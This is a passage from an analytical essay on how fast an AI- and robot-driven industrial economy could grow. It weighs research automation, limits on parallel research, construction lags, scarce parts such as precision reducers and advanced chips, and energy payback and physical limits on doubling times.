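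### A jump in research before robots are plentiful

So far the model has tied research effort to the number of machines. But AI systems can do the thinking part of research as soon as there are enough computer chips to run them, which could be years before there are many capable robots. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect that soon after AI can automate AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. If some of these automated researchers worked on robots and factories, the first automated factories might use much better designs than today's.

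Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that such researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. If productivity grows 1.5% a year, a century of progress makes the economy 4.4 times as productive. If all of that gain applied to building machines, a doubling time of one year would already have fallen to less than three months when the industrial explosion began.

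In the research model, with a λ of 1 and a β of 3, achieving this in ten years requires about 190 times today's effective research effort for the whole decade. Having 190 times as many researchers may not be enough, because they might duplicate each other's work or wait for experiments.

Suppose the number of researchers rises a hundredfold and then stays constant, with no new laboratories or machines. Starting from progress of 1.5% a year, the time it takes to double the level of technology depends heavily on what limits them:

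| Assumption | Rise in effective research effort | Time to double technology |
|---|---|---|
| Every researcher is as useful as the last | 100-fold | 1.6 years |
| Researchers duplicate each other's work (λ = 0.5, β = 1.5) | 10-fold | 8 years |
| More thinking can partly replace experiments | 16-fold | 10 years |
| Nothing can replace experiments | 2.5-fold | just over 60 years |

In the last two rows, research is assumed to be 60% thinking and 40% physical experiments. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also assume 60% for chip research. If nothing can replace experiments, even infinitely fast thinking removes only 60% of the time a project takes, so research becomes at most 2.5 times as fast. Technology would then take longer to double than the 46 years implied by historical growth, because past growth relied on research effort rising continually.

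Even with ideal researchers, an early jump in research effort would mostly shorten the first doublings of technology and do less for later ones. In the top row, the first doubling takes 1.6 years and the second takes more than 12, because each needs eight times as much research as the one before. To keep going, the economy would need ever more research effort, which a growing stock of machines could provide. If growing industry continued to support a hundred times as much research as it otherwise would, factories of any given size would eventually double about three times as fast.

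In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Physical bottlenecks are weak in software, so evidence from software may greatly overstate the jump in robotics. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, objected more broadly, telling podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the idea of an intelligence explosion singles out one of many inputs, like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion".

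### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers it implausible that enough researchers could make research go arbitrarily fast, as the standard model allows. His example is a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

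The model produces nearly as strange results for robots. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If the doubling time starts at four years and β is 3, then with a hundred times as many ideal researchers the next doubling would take seven weeks. That would hardly be enough time to order parts for a new prototype and assemble it, let alone complete several rounds of testing.

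Trammell's solution is to add a ceiling. At any moment, effective research effort is either the effort available or the most that existing tools can divide up and coordinate, whichever is smaller. Better tools raise the ceiling. A sufficiently accurate simulator of a production line, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. For AI research, what happens next depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

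- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard model still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to keep technology growing at a constant rate, automation may make progress faster but won't make it accelerate indefinitely.

Self-reproducing factories would do better than AI software in the last of these cases. If technology improves at a constant rate, machines become easier to build every year, so their doubling time keeps falling, at a pace that doesn't depend on how many machines there are. If technology doubled every four years, a doubling time of one year would shrink to a month in about 14 years. If it doubled every year, this would take 3.6 years. The ceiling on parallel research can therefore prevent the blow-up in the model while doubling times continue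 to shrink.

AI researchers might be easier to coordinate than human ones. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects this could raise the limit a great deal, but only once. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would. In the Epoch AI interview, he added that developers could also raise the limit by building larger minds instead of dividing a project among many small ones.

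No one knows how many AI agents can work on a research problem before adding more stops helping. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. His example is making the training of a small language model more efficient. The same test for a gearbox or a casting process would also need a workshop, and the results would depend on how many prototypes the workshop could build.

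### Prototypes and endurance tests

Some physical tests take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a robot's elbow joint has to last 10,000 hours. Running one continuously for that long takes nearly 14 months. Testing a hundred joints for 100 hours each gives the same total, but it would reveal only defects that appear early and miss a bearing that always wears out after 6,000 hours. Engineers can shorten the test with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but then they need evidence that the joint fails the same way it would in normal use.

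More robots can build more test rigs, so that no design has to wait its turn, but they can't make a joint age faster. Suppose each generation of equipment is 20% better than the last and takes six months to design, build and test. Going from yearly to monthly doublings would take almost 14 generations, or about seven years. That is close to the 5.3 years in the model without testing delays, so tests of this length would slow progress only a little at first. But by the time the stock was doubling monthly, keeping up with the model would take a new generation about once a month.

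Rapid growth would shorten some of these tests. Binder's argument for cheap equipment that wears out sooner implies that a machine in a fast-growing economy might only have to last a year or two, so engineers wouldn't need to prove that it will last for 20. They could also start production before the tests were finished and replace the parts that failed. That risk would be reasonable for a warehouse robot but not for a dam or a chemical plant.

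AI could also reduce the number of tests by choosing them better, though each test would still take as long as before. If the improvement in research taste measured in *TasteVal* carried over to hardware, each doubling of efficiency would halve the number of prototypes a laboratory needs to learn the same amount, for example from 100 to 50.

Nearly all the measurements so far come from software, so whether the skill carries over is mostly unknown. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives reasons to expect slower progress in chip hardware. Researchers pass on much of their specialised knowledge in person, which leaves less data for training AI, and the need for physical experiments makes it harder to check automatically whether a design works. Robotics and factory engineering share both problems. The most useful measurement would compare how long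 similar projects take, with and without AI, to get from a first design to a tested machine. Faster drawings and simulations would shorten the doubling time only if they also led to a tested machine sooner.

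## How much do building times and scarce parts hold back acceleration?

A tested design adds no output until someone has built a factory that uses it. With today's designs, building times would lengthen each doubling by only a few months. They would become the main limit once industry was doubling every few months, because a new factory could take longer than that to build. Scarce parts would be a problem sooner, because shortages of precision gears and advanced chips could delay the early doublings until their makers had expanded their own plants.

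### How a lag slows growth

A lag is the time between committing resources to new equipment and that equipment producing anything. Binder shows its effect with an imaginary economy that has only one kind of capital, K, and reinvests all its output. Let r be the rate at which it would grow if new machines started work at once. With a lag of τ years, the machines that start work today come from the output of τ years ago, so

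K′(t) = r × K(t − τ)

If the economy grows steadily at rate g, its stock τ years ago was smaller by a factor of e^(gτ). Dividing both sides by today's stock gives g = r / e^(gτ), or

g × e^(gτ) = r

When the lag τ is much shorter than the doubling time, e^(gτ) is close to 1 and the growth rate g is close to r, so better machines raise g by nearly as much as they raise r. When the lag is longer than the doubling time, e^(gτ) dominates, so g rises only logarithmically with r and stays somewhat below ln(rτ)/τ.

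Suppose r starts at 0.69, which would mean a doubling time of one year without a lag. These are the doubling times as machines get better at making machines:

| Rise in r | No lag | One-month lag | Three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12.7 months | 13.9 months |
| 10-fold | 5 weeks | 54 days | 80 days |
| 100-fold | 3.7 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| 1,000-fold | 9 hours | 7 days | 17 days |

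With a three-month lag, a hundredfold improvement in r shortens the doubling time only 14-fold, from about 14 months to one month. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold improvement.

The table also shows that faster building matters more as growth speeds up. Cutting the lag from three months to one takes five weeks off the first doubling time, but it halves the doubling time after r has risen a hundredfold. At the start, a 1% rise in r increases the growth rate by 0.87%. By the time the economy doubles monthly, the same rise increases it by 0.32%, while a 1% cut in the lag increases it by 0.68%. The two changes have the same effect when the doubling time is about two months. Once the doubling time is shorter than that, engineers would do better to work on faster construction than on machines that need less steel or machine time.

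### Why a constant lag prevents a blow-up

In the feedback model of experience in production, r rises with the stock of machines, and the stock becomes infinite on a definite date. A constant construction lag prevents this if builders fix a factory's design when they start work on it. If the lag is three months, for example, all the factories that will open in the next three months are already under construction. Their builders have committed a finite number of machines to them and chosen designs that take a finite amount of work, so the stock three months from now must be finite. The same argument then applies to each later three-month period.

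Switching to newer designs halfway through a project would speed things up a little. But the machines committed at the start would still limit the work, so the blow-up wouldn't return unless r doubled with less than one doubling of the stock.

With a three-month lag, growth would keep accelerating, but less sharply. Suppose r starts at 0.69 and doubles after every four doublings of the stock, in line with evidence from past research. After growing a thousandfold, the economy would be doubling about every four months, compared with every nine weeks without a lag. That thousandfold growth would take about six and a half years instead of just under five. After 10,000-fold growth, the most that Davidson and Hadshar think energy supplies might allow, the doubling time would be about three months instead of five weeks.

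All this depends on the lag staying constant. If builders halved the lag every time r doubled, the growth rate would also double, and growth in the model would again become infinite in a finite time.

### How long factories take to build today

A new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China if demand were massive and money were not a constraint, according to Denain and Rivière, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. Western manufacturers could save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months. Ford converted its Louisville plant, which has 3 million square feet of floor space, from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

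The figure for China is based largely on Tesla's plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives 168 days for the same plant, presumably because it counts only construction. The eight-month figure is the better guide to growth, because a plant can't add to output until its equipment is installed and running.

Floor space doesn't look like a serious obstacle. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory could make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, based on a discounted version of the production target for Agility Robotics' RoboFab plant. Making 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times the 2025 output, would take about 110 million square feet, which they compare to 20 of Tesla's largest plants. They estimate that building the factories would take about 40,000 workers. Running the factories would take another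 40,000 to 120,000 people, who could train during construction.

The average lag is shorter than the building time because builders commit materials gradually. In a six-month project, the first materials wait six months and the last hardly wait at all, so Binder uses half the building time. This table from his model uses today's production methods, with factories running around the clock and a lag of about five weeks for equipment:

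| Average lag for buildings | Typical building time | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.75 a year | 11 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 6 months | 1 year | 0.66 | 13 months |
| 1 year | 2 years | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 2 years | 4 years | 0.48 | 17 months |

Building at the fastest Chinese speeds instead of Western ones would therefore save only about two months per doubling. Binder's conclusion that lags don't prevent rapid growth holds for doubling times of around a year.

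This is less reliable when growth is much faster, and so is the rule that the effective lag is half the building time. If the economy doubles every month, a machine committed at the start of a six-month project could otherwise have multiplied 64-fold by the end. The materials committed early then account for most of the growth lost by waiting, and the effective lag is nearly four months instead of three.

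### Could AI shorten the lag?

Much of the wait for equipment today is time spent in a queue. A large power transformer takes about three months to build, but buyers wait years because manufacturers have a backlog of orders. Binder leaves these queues out of his estimates, which is reasonable for an economy whose industries all grow at the same rate. But during the shift towards making machines, orders would rise faster than capacity, and the queues would probably get longer.

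Production itself is often quick. Binder allows three days for iron and steel, a week for aluminium or cement, and one to three weeks for most manufactured goods. Advanced chips take 90 days, an aircraft takes 9 to 12 months and a ship's hull takes a year. He assumes that AI could make most production cycles three times as fast and shipping 1.3 to 3 times as fast. New steelworks, refineries and chip plants must also be tested and adjusted before they run properly, and he assumes AI could cut the time this takes to about a third.

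He thinks robot crews working day and night with prefabricated parts could cut the time to build a factory to three to six months, an average lag of six weeks to three months. The best projects already come close to this, so the assumption is modest for industry as a whole, although nobody has built every kind of plant that fast. The estimate excludes time spent waiting for permits.

As with endurance tests, some steps have a minimum physical duration that extra robots wouldn't shorten. Concrete usually takes about a month to reach full strength, and precast concrete parts need about two weeks to cure. The heat-resistant lining of a furnace has to dry and warm up slowly or it will crack. Chemical plants have to condition their catalysts, and chip plants have to run real wafers to find out what is going wrong.

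Engineers could avoid some of these steps by choosing different designs. A steel frame on small foundations needs much less concrete, though it might cost more. Rapid growth would justify a high price for speed. In an economy that doubles every year, finishing a factory three months sooner is worth paying 19% more for it. If the economy doubles every three months, it is worth paying twice as much, and if it doubles every month, eight times as much. Builders would increasingly favour equipment made on a production line over equipment assembled on site. Small, standardised products such as solar panels might have lags of only days.

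The biggest uncertainty about lags is how much redesign could shorten them. The estimates of three to six months come from projects run by people, with designs that weren't chosen mainly for speed, so shorter times may be possible. But a furnace or a chip plant may be much harder to redesign than a warehouse.

### Precision gears and other scarce parts

A finished robot factory still needs components. Denain and Rivière compared the world's current output of each major part with the number a robot needs. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful. Building a million humanoids a year would take less than 0.1% of the cameras manufacturers already make.

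The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints. They turn the fast, weak rotation of a small motor into a slow, strong movement that can lift a limb. Denain and Rivière describe a typical humanoid with six planetary reducers, in joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, in joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type limits output to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year.

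| Part | Humanoids a year that current supply could equip | Doublings from 2025 output |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 5.0 |
| Strain wave reducers (compact gears for wrists and fingers) | 1 million | 6.0 |
| Torque sensors, high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 6.3 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 6.6 |
| Lead screws, ball screws | 2.5 million | 7.3 |
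| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.9 |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 8.2 |

These ceilings assume that robot makers could buy the whole world supply, which they couldn't, since other industries need the same parts. But the figures for parts other than reducers are probably too low, because the makers of those parts publish little data.

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach the reducer ceiling in about 2028. Doubling the supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers would let output double only once more before strain wave reducers also ran short, and torque sensors soon after. All the ceilings in the table lie within about three doublings of each other. Rapid expansion would therefore need many suppliers to grow at the same time, which is harder to organise than fixing a single shortage.

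None of these parts is exceptionally hard to make. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres that chips require, and their factories don't need clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily, and they work close to their suppliers and customers, so they can improve their products quickly. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. A surge in demand could plausibly raise output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

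If the industry adopted highly dexterous hands, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers, and current supply would equip fewer than 170,000 humanoids a year. Warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need such hands, so a reducer shortage may not slow production of the first useful robots.

Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoid robots a year could be made by the end of 2030, given the limits on factories and parts. They suppose that output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and that demand then jumps. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, which implies that output doubles every 9 to 12 months. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on schedule, which implies a doubling every 6 to 8 months. Anything above 15 million would take unusual luck and probably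 robots with simple hands. Most of 2028 would be spent building capacity, so output would have to grow faster than these averages in 2029 and 2030.

Those estimates leave out capable robots, which could help build reducer plants as well as robot plants. Their help would shorten the later doublings more than the first ones. A part that is scarce today but can be made with ordinary machine tools would cause a delay of a year or two, but a part whose production can only double every three years would keep holding back everything that depends on it.

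### The dispute over advanced chips

Advanced chips are the scarce part most likely to hold back acceleration. They control the robots and run the AI systems that replace office workers. A reader commenting on the first part of Binder's series suggested that cutting-edge chip production could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and that doubling it every year with current technology might be difficult. The reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion.

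Binder (commenting as djbinder) replied that chips make up too little of the capital to be the bottleneck, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. If chip plants take longer to build than other factories, the economy can compensate by building more of them. In his fastest-growing economy, data centres account for only 0.5% of output.

The reader wasn't convinced, arguing that a small share of capital helps only if extra spending can speed up a very complex industry with long lead times. The reader added that the shortage might arrive after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Another commenter asked whether the difficulty was limited to the most advanced chips, since production of older types should be much easier to expand.

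Binder conceded that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that the problem could be hidden inside one of the larger sectors in his tables. He agreed that chips could slow growth considerably if AI needed a thousand times as much computing power as he assumed, but he expected falling costs to remove the problem soon.

A critic of Davidson and Hadshar's note pointed out that a new mine takes about 2.6 years to build and bring into production, after nearly two years of planning and permits and a decade or more of exploration. One of the note's authors replied that a three-year building time doesn't mean the number of mines can only double every three years. If robots double every year, builders can start enough mines to have eight times as many after three years. Mines are cheap compared with other industrial capital, so the economy could put a larger share of its robots to work on them.

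This reply is correct at a doubling time of one year, but it gets weaker as growth speeds up. Suppose chip plants and their special equipment make up 1% of an economy's capital, and that this capital waits an average of 18 months before it produces anything, as it would if a plant took three years to build. The cost of waiting rises steeply as the doubling time falls:

| Doubling time of the economy | Growth of the economy during the wait | Effective cost of chip plants, compared with all other capital |
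|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8-fold | 3% |
| 6 months | 8-fold | 8% |
| 3 months | 64-fold | 65% |
| 1 month | about 260,000-fold | about 2,600 times as much |

Binder is right about the top two rows. By the third, the chip industry would use about two-thirds as many resources as the rest of the economy, and the scenario in the last row is impossible. An economy could double monthly only if it built chip plants much faster, stopped needing so many new chips, or found a different way of making them. Starting early also requires planners to know years in advance how many chips the economy will need, and of what kind.

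The most detailed argument that AI would speed up chip production only slightly comes from an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* considers AI that does all office work ten times as fast as people, with capable humanoid robots to help. It estimates that growth in advanced chip capacity would rise from 14% a year to only 17–18% over the following two to three years. That would shorten the doubling time from about 5.3 years to a little over four.

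The engineer's reasons are mostly about how long physical steps take. An advanced chip plant takes two to four years to build. It needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, cost about $300 million each and come from a single company, ASML of the Netherlands. Customers wait 12 to 18 months for a machine, and installing it takes seven to nine months. Once the machines are running, the manufacturer needs another one to two years to raise the share of chips that work, because production involves thousands of steps that affect each other in ways nobody can fully simulate. AI could analyse each failure faster, but it would still have to wait for the next batch of wafers, which can take months to finish.

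These durations are good evidence that chip plants have an unusually long lag. They are weaker evidence for growth of 17–18%, which the engineer calls a guess based on personal experience. A company could start ten plants at once even if each takes three years to build, and its suppliers could build copies of their own factories in the meantime. The forecast also covers such a short period that most new plants wouldn't open before it ends.

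Experts disagree about whether a shortage of skilled workers also holds back chip production. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that it would limit how much computing power manufacturers could produce by 2034, though they still consider a significant expansion plausible. The Samsung engineer thinks technicians aren't a serious constraint, because companies can train many of them within months. Full automation would remove much of the bottleneck if Negele and colleagues are right, but robots would help little if the engineer is right, because the plants already run almost without people except for maintenance and repairs.

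ASML's plans show how fast the industry expands when demand is very strong. The company planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). At 30% a year, capacity would double in about 2.6 years, much faster than the engineer forecasts for chip capacity. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because ASML's capacity is the number of machines it can make in a year, and the number in use would grow more slowly at first. The plan also falls far short of the rough tripling of EUV output within two years that the engineer would accept as proof of being wrong.

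Even with this expansion, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). The company is looking for ways to add more capacity, and began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026. Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, the kind of early ordering that Binder's argument relies on.

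Part of the present chip shortage comes from caution about investing. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was limiting the expansion of AI because it hadn't committed to investing as much as its customers wanted. A company that spends $10–25 billion on a plant has to believe that demand will still be there when the plant opens years later. If automation shortened building times, it would reduce the risk that demand falls before the plant opens, but wouldn't remove it.

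## What physical limits bound the shortest doubling time?

A power system designed to copy itself as fast as possible could double in a few weeks, according to Binder's engineering estimate. Nobody has a comparable estimate for robots, chips or a whole economy, and those may double more slowly. An economy on Earth couldn't keep up such a pace for long, because its energy use would reach 5% of the sunlight that hits the planet after only about nine doublings.

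### The energy payback bound

An energy system's energy payback time is how long it needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make from raw materials and produces 10 MJ a day. Its payback time is ten days. If all its output goes into making more panels, it provides the energy for a tenth of a new panel each day. As with the payback time of any other sector, the growth rate g can't exceed one divided by this time, or 0.1 a day. The doubling time is therefore at least 0.693 times the payback time, or about a week in this example, even if labour, factories and everything else are free. This limit applies to steady growth. Robot makers could exceed it for a few doublings by taking electricity from other users or burning stored fuel.

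Today's large solar plants take about a year or more to generate as much energy as it took to build them, so doublings of a few weeks would need a very different design. This time depends on how many kilograms of material each watt requires and how much energy it takes to make each kilogram.

The second of these has a floor set by thermodynamics. Iron ore, for example, is iron bound to oxygen, and no process can separate them with less than a certain amount of energy, known as the Gibbs free energy. Binder compares this minimum with what industry uses today:

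| Material | Energy used today (MJ per kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |

The theoretical minimum energy needed to produce copper from its ore is negative, because the ore contains sulfur, which releases more energy when it oxidises than extracting the metal requires. In practice, producing copper still takes energy, because a mine has to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

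The gap between current energy use and the physical minimum is smaller than it looks, because today's figures include heat that power stations lose when they make electricity from fuel. The best iron and aluminium plants already use at most about twice the minimum energy, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. AI could therefore cut the energy per kilogram by only a factor of a few, and larger savings would have to come from using less material.

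### A solar power system built to last one year

Binder's design uses as little material as possible. He chose solar power, although fossil fuel and nuclear plants could in principle also generate as much energy as it takes to build them within days or weeks. Fossil fuels run out and warm the climate, and nuclear plants are large and slow to build.

The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a material that absorbs light so strongly that each layer need only be half a micrometre thick. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 MJ to make. In a sunny place it delivers 40 watts on average, counting nights, so it generates the energy used to make it in 28 hours. An ordinary panel is much heavier, mainly because it has to survive outdoors for 25 years.

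The rest of the system takes more energy than the panels do. It includes cables, voltage converters, a transmission line 1,000 km long and iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust. The batteries return only about 55% of the energy put into them, so the panels have to cover a larger area. Converted into days of output, the energy costs are:

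| Part of the system | Payback with today's processes | Payback at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Batteries | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Total | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

The energy payback time depends more on the distance between the solar field and the factories than on the panels. It falls to 4.3 days if the factories are next to the solar field and rises to 28 days if they are 3,000 km away. Leaving out the batteries saves energy over short distances but not long ones, because without them the transmission line has to carry the whole midday peak and needs about 2.5 times as much metal.

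Two parts of the design are unproven. Panels with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but nobody makes them on a large scale. Binder assumes 25% under standard test conditions, which falls to about 20% outdoors. A catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would have to last a year.

### Adding the factories and the waiting

The 10.4 days include the energy that goes into the power system, but not the energy used to build the smelters, factories and trucks that produce the system. This omission hardly matters in a slow-growing economy, because the energy used to build a smelter is spread over decades of output. But if the economy doubles every two weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old, so that energy is spread over much less output.

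Take the cell that makes aluminium for the transmission line. Building it takes 2.6 million MJ, and the aluminium it produces in a year takes about 62 million MJ to make. It therefore has to run for about 16 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. Binder made similar estimates for 36 processes and added them up. With g measured per day, the result for the design with batteries and a 1,000 km line is

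g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The term 154g accounts for the energy used to build the factories. It rises with growth because younger factories have had less time to offset that energy. Solving for g gives 0.054 a day, so the full payback time is nearly 19 days and the doubling time is 13 days. The doubling time would be 7 days if building factories took no energy.

Delays lengthen this a little more. Copper refining takes about a week, for instance, and a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. These are the results for all four of Binder's designs:

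| Design | Shortest doubling time, with factories | With factories and lags |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the factories, no batteries | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Next to the factories, with batteries | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no batteries | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with batteries | 13 days | 16 days |

If materials also spend up to twelve days in transit between each step and the next, the range is about ten days to a month.

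The last column is based on very short building times. Claude estimated that robots could finish most of the plants in two to three weeks and the hottest furnaces in five weeks. Elsewhere in his series, Binder assumes that robots take three to six months to build a factory. With Binder's times, the same equation gives a doubling time of 24 to 33 days for the design with batteries and a long line.

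Binder may also underestimate the energy needed to build the plants. He assumes that most need one to six times less energy to build, for the work they do, than similar industries need today, and that delivery trucks need 19 times less. He finds that with today's factories and trucks, the doubling time would be 32 days before accounting for lags. Combining today's factories with building times of three to six months gives roughly six to eight weeks. A doubling time of weeks is therefore a fairly robust estimate for the power system, provided the panels and batteries work, but two weeks is optimistic.

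### Robots, chips and other complex machines

The bound on energy does not predict how fast the economy would grow, because with today's production methods the economy would take about five and a half months to double even if energy were free. Shortening that to a few weeks would require redesigning nearly everything else as thoroughly as Binder redesigned the power supply.

He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. For example, there is no thermodynamic minimum from which an engineer could calculate how quickly a factory could make a robot's gearbox. Machine tools have a payback time of 29 days in today's tables, so they can't double faster than about every 20 days unless their design or production improves.

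Chips are probably the hardest case. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to make, and an economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 86-fold in that time. Nobody has published a design for a chip plant that copies itself quickly, so it is unclear how much engineers could shorten the production time.

### How fast living things multiply

In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar instead look at organisms, which already copy themselves. They want an example complex enough to go on to build a modern economy, so they exclude bacteria and look for animals with brains. The table also includes algae and duckweed, a tiny floating plant, for comparison.

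| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions |
|---|---|
| Fastest algae and cyanobacteria | a couple of hours |
| Some other bacteria | hours |
| Duckweed | 1.3–4.5 days |
| Fruit flies | days |
| Rats | about 6 weeks |

A population can double in much less time than its members take to mature. If an insect takes two weeks to mature and each generation is 50 times as large as the last, the population doubles every two and a half days. Factories could also double in less time than it takes to build one if each helped to build many others, so a three-week building time doesn't rule out weekly doublings.

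Davidson and Hadshar conclude from examples such as fruit flies that the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks. Fruit flies show that a system with senses, muscles and a brain can multiply that fast. But they eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas a robot economy has to make its materials from mined rock.

A reader of the note put rough numbers on this difference. The time a machine needs to make its own weight in new machines is about

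energy needed per kilogram / power available per kilogram

For industrial equipment, the reader estimated that making each kilogram takes 100 MJ and that the equipment has 1–10 watts of power per kilogram, which gives a doubling time of between four months and three years. An animal that builds its body from food needs only about 1 MJ per kilogram, so with the same power it could double its weight in one to twelve days. By these order-of-magnitude figures, prepared food makes copying about a hundred times faster.

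One of the note's authors replied that plants make their own food and still multiply quickly, as duckweed does. This reply works well for materials made from air and water but less well for metals, because duckweed absorbs nutrients that are already dissolved, while a steelworks first has to mine and separate its iron. Binder's panel takes about 41 MJ per kilogram to make, but it is so light that it produces 400 watts per kilogram. It therefore generates the energy used to make it in 28 hours, which is close to the doubling time of the fastest duckweed. This comparison favors the panel, because duckweed also copies all the machinery needed to make more duckweed.

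Organisms may also multiply more slowly than well-designed machines could. Natural selection favours whatever survives predators, disease and hunger, which isn't always what multiplies fastest. An animal has to carry its digestive and reproductive systems everywhere, but an excavator can leave its refinery and repair shop behind. Cells also can't work at the temperature of a steel furnace. Davidson and Hadshar call days or weeks an "upper bound" on how fast robots could double, but biology can't provide a speed limit, because an organism that copies itself quickly only proves that such a speed is possible.

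Biological examples are a weaker guide to a whole economy. Algae can't generate electricity, hold up a bridge or send energy to another city. Rats can do many things with their paws, but they don't make ball bearings. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that machines could multiply first and then switch to building more complex things, either by a built-in instinct or on instructions from AI. Machines instructed by AI wouldn't need brains of their own, so very simple organisms may be more relevant than the note suggests. The only biological precedent for this switch is humans, who built industry very slowly.

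### What nanotechnology could change

Very small machines would avoid some of these limits but not the energy bound. Binder points out that an economy built on nanotechnology would still need to store power overnight and transmit it. However they are made, batteries can hold only as much energy per kilogram as chemical bonds allow, and long thin wires waste power through electrical resistance. He therefore expects such an economy to take weeks to double, as his own design would.

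If the machines used solar power where and when they collected it, they would need neither batteries nor long wires. The main limit would then be how thin a light-absorbing film can be, and Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days. He calculates only the energy required, so this isn't evidence that anyone could build such machines.

Small machines lose some of their advantages in large numbers. When cells pile up, the ones inside can't shed heat as easily, and they depend on whatever reaches them through the outer layers. Crowding also limits the light available to each machine. A film as heavy as Binder's panel, 100 grams per square metre, could grow from one kilogram to cover all the land on Earth in 44 doublings. If it doubled daily, it would run out of sunlit land in about six weeks.

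### How many robots could Earth power?

The doubling times in the research and experience models fall gradually as industry grows, so they may never reach a few weeks if Earth fills up first. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much room there is from the energy supply:

- About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach Earth.
- Robots use 5% of it, or 10^16 watts.
- Each humanoid needs 100 watts, like a human body.

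That is enough for 100 trillion humanoids. The billionfold growth in the experience-curve calculation comes from this figure, and the calculation gave doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last is physically impossible because no factory can assemble anything that quickly.

The estimate of 10^14 robots is too high for an ordinary industrial economy because it assumes that all the energy goes into running the robots, with none left for smelters, chip plants or data centres. Its figure of 100 watts per robot is also optimistic. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes about 1 kilowatt, which alone cuts the number to 10^13.

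Land is another constraint. Binder calculates that his panels would produce about 6 × 10^15 watts if they covered all the land on Earth. Reaching 10^16 watts would need more efficient panels or vast solar fields at sea. The 10^14 humanoids would also need space, since there would be two for every three square metres of land.

The greatest weakness is that the billionfold growth applies only to humanoids, not to industry as a whole. People already use about 2 × 10^13 watts, so a limit of 10^16 watts lets energy use grow only 500-fold, or nine doublings instead of thirty.

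### Would minerals run out first?

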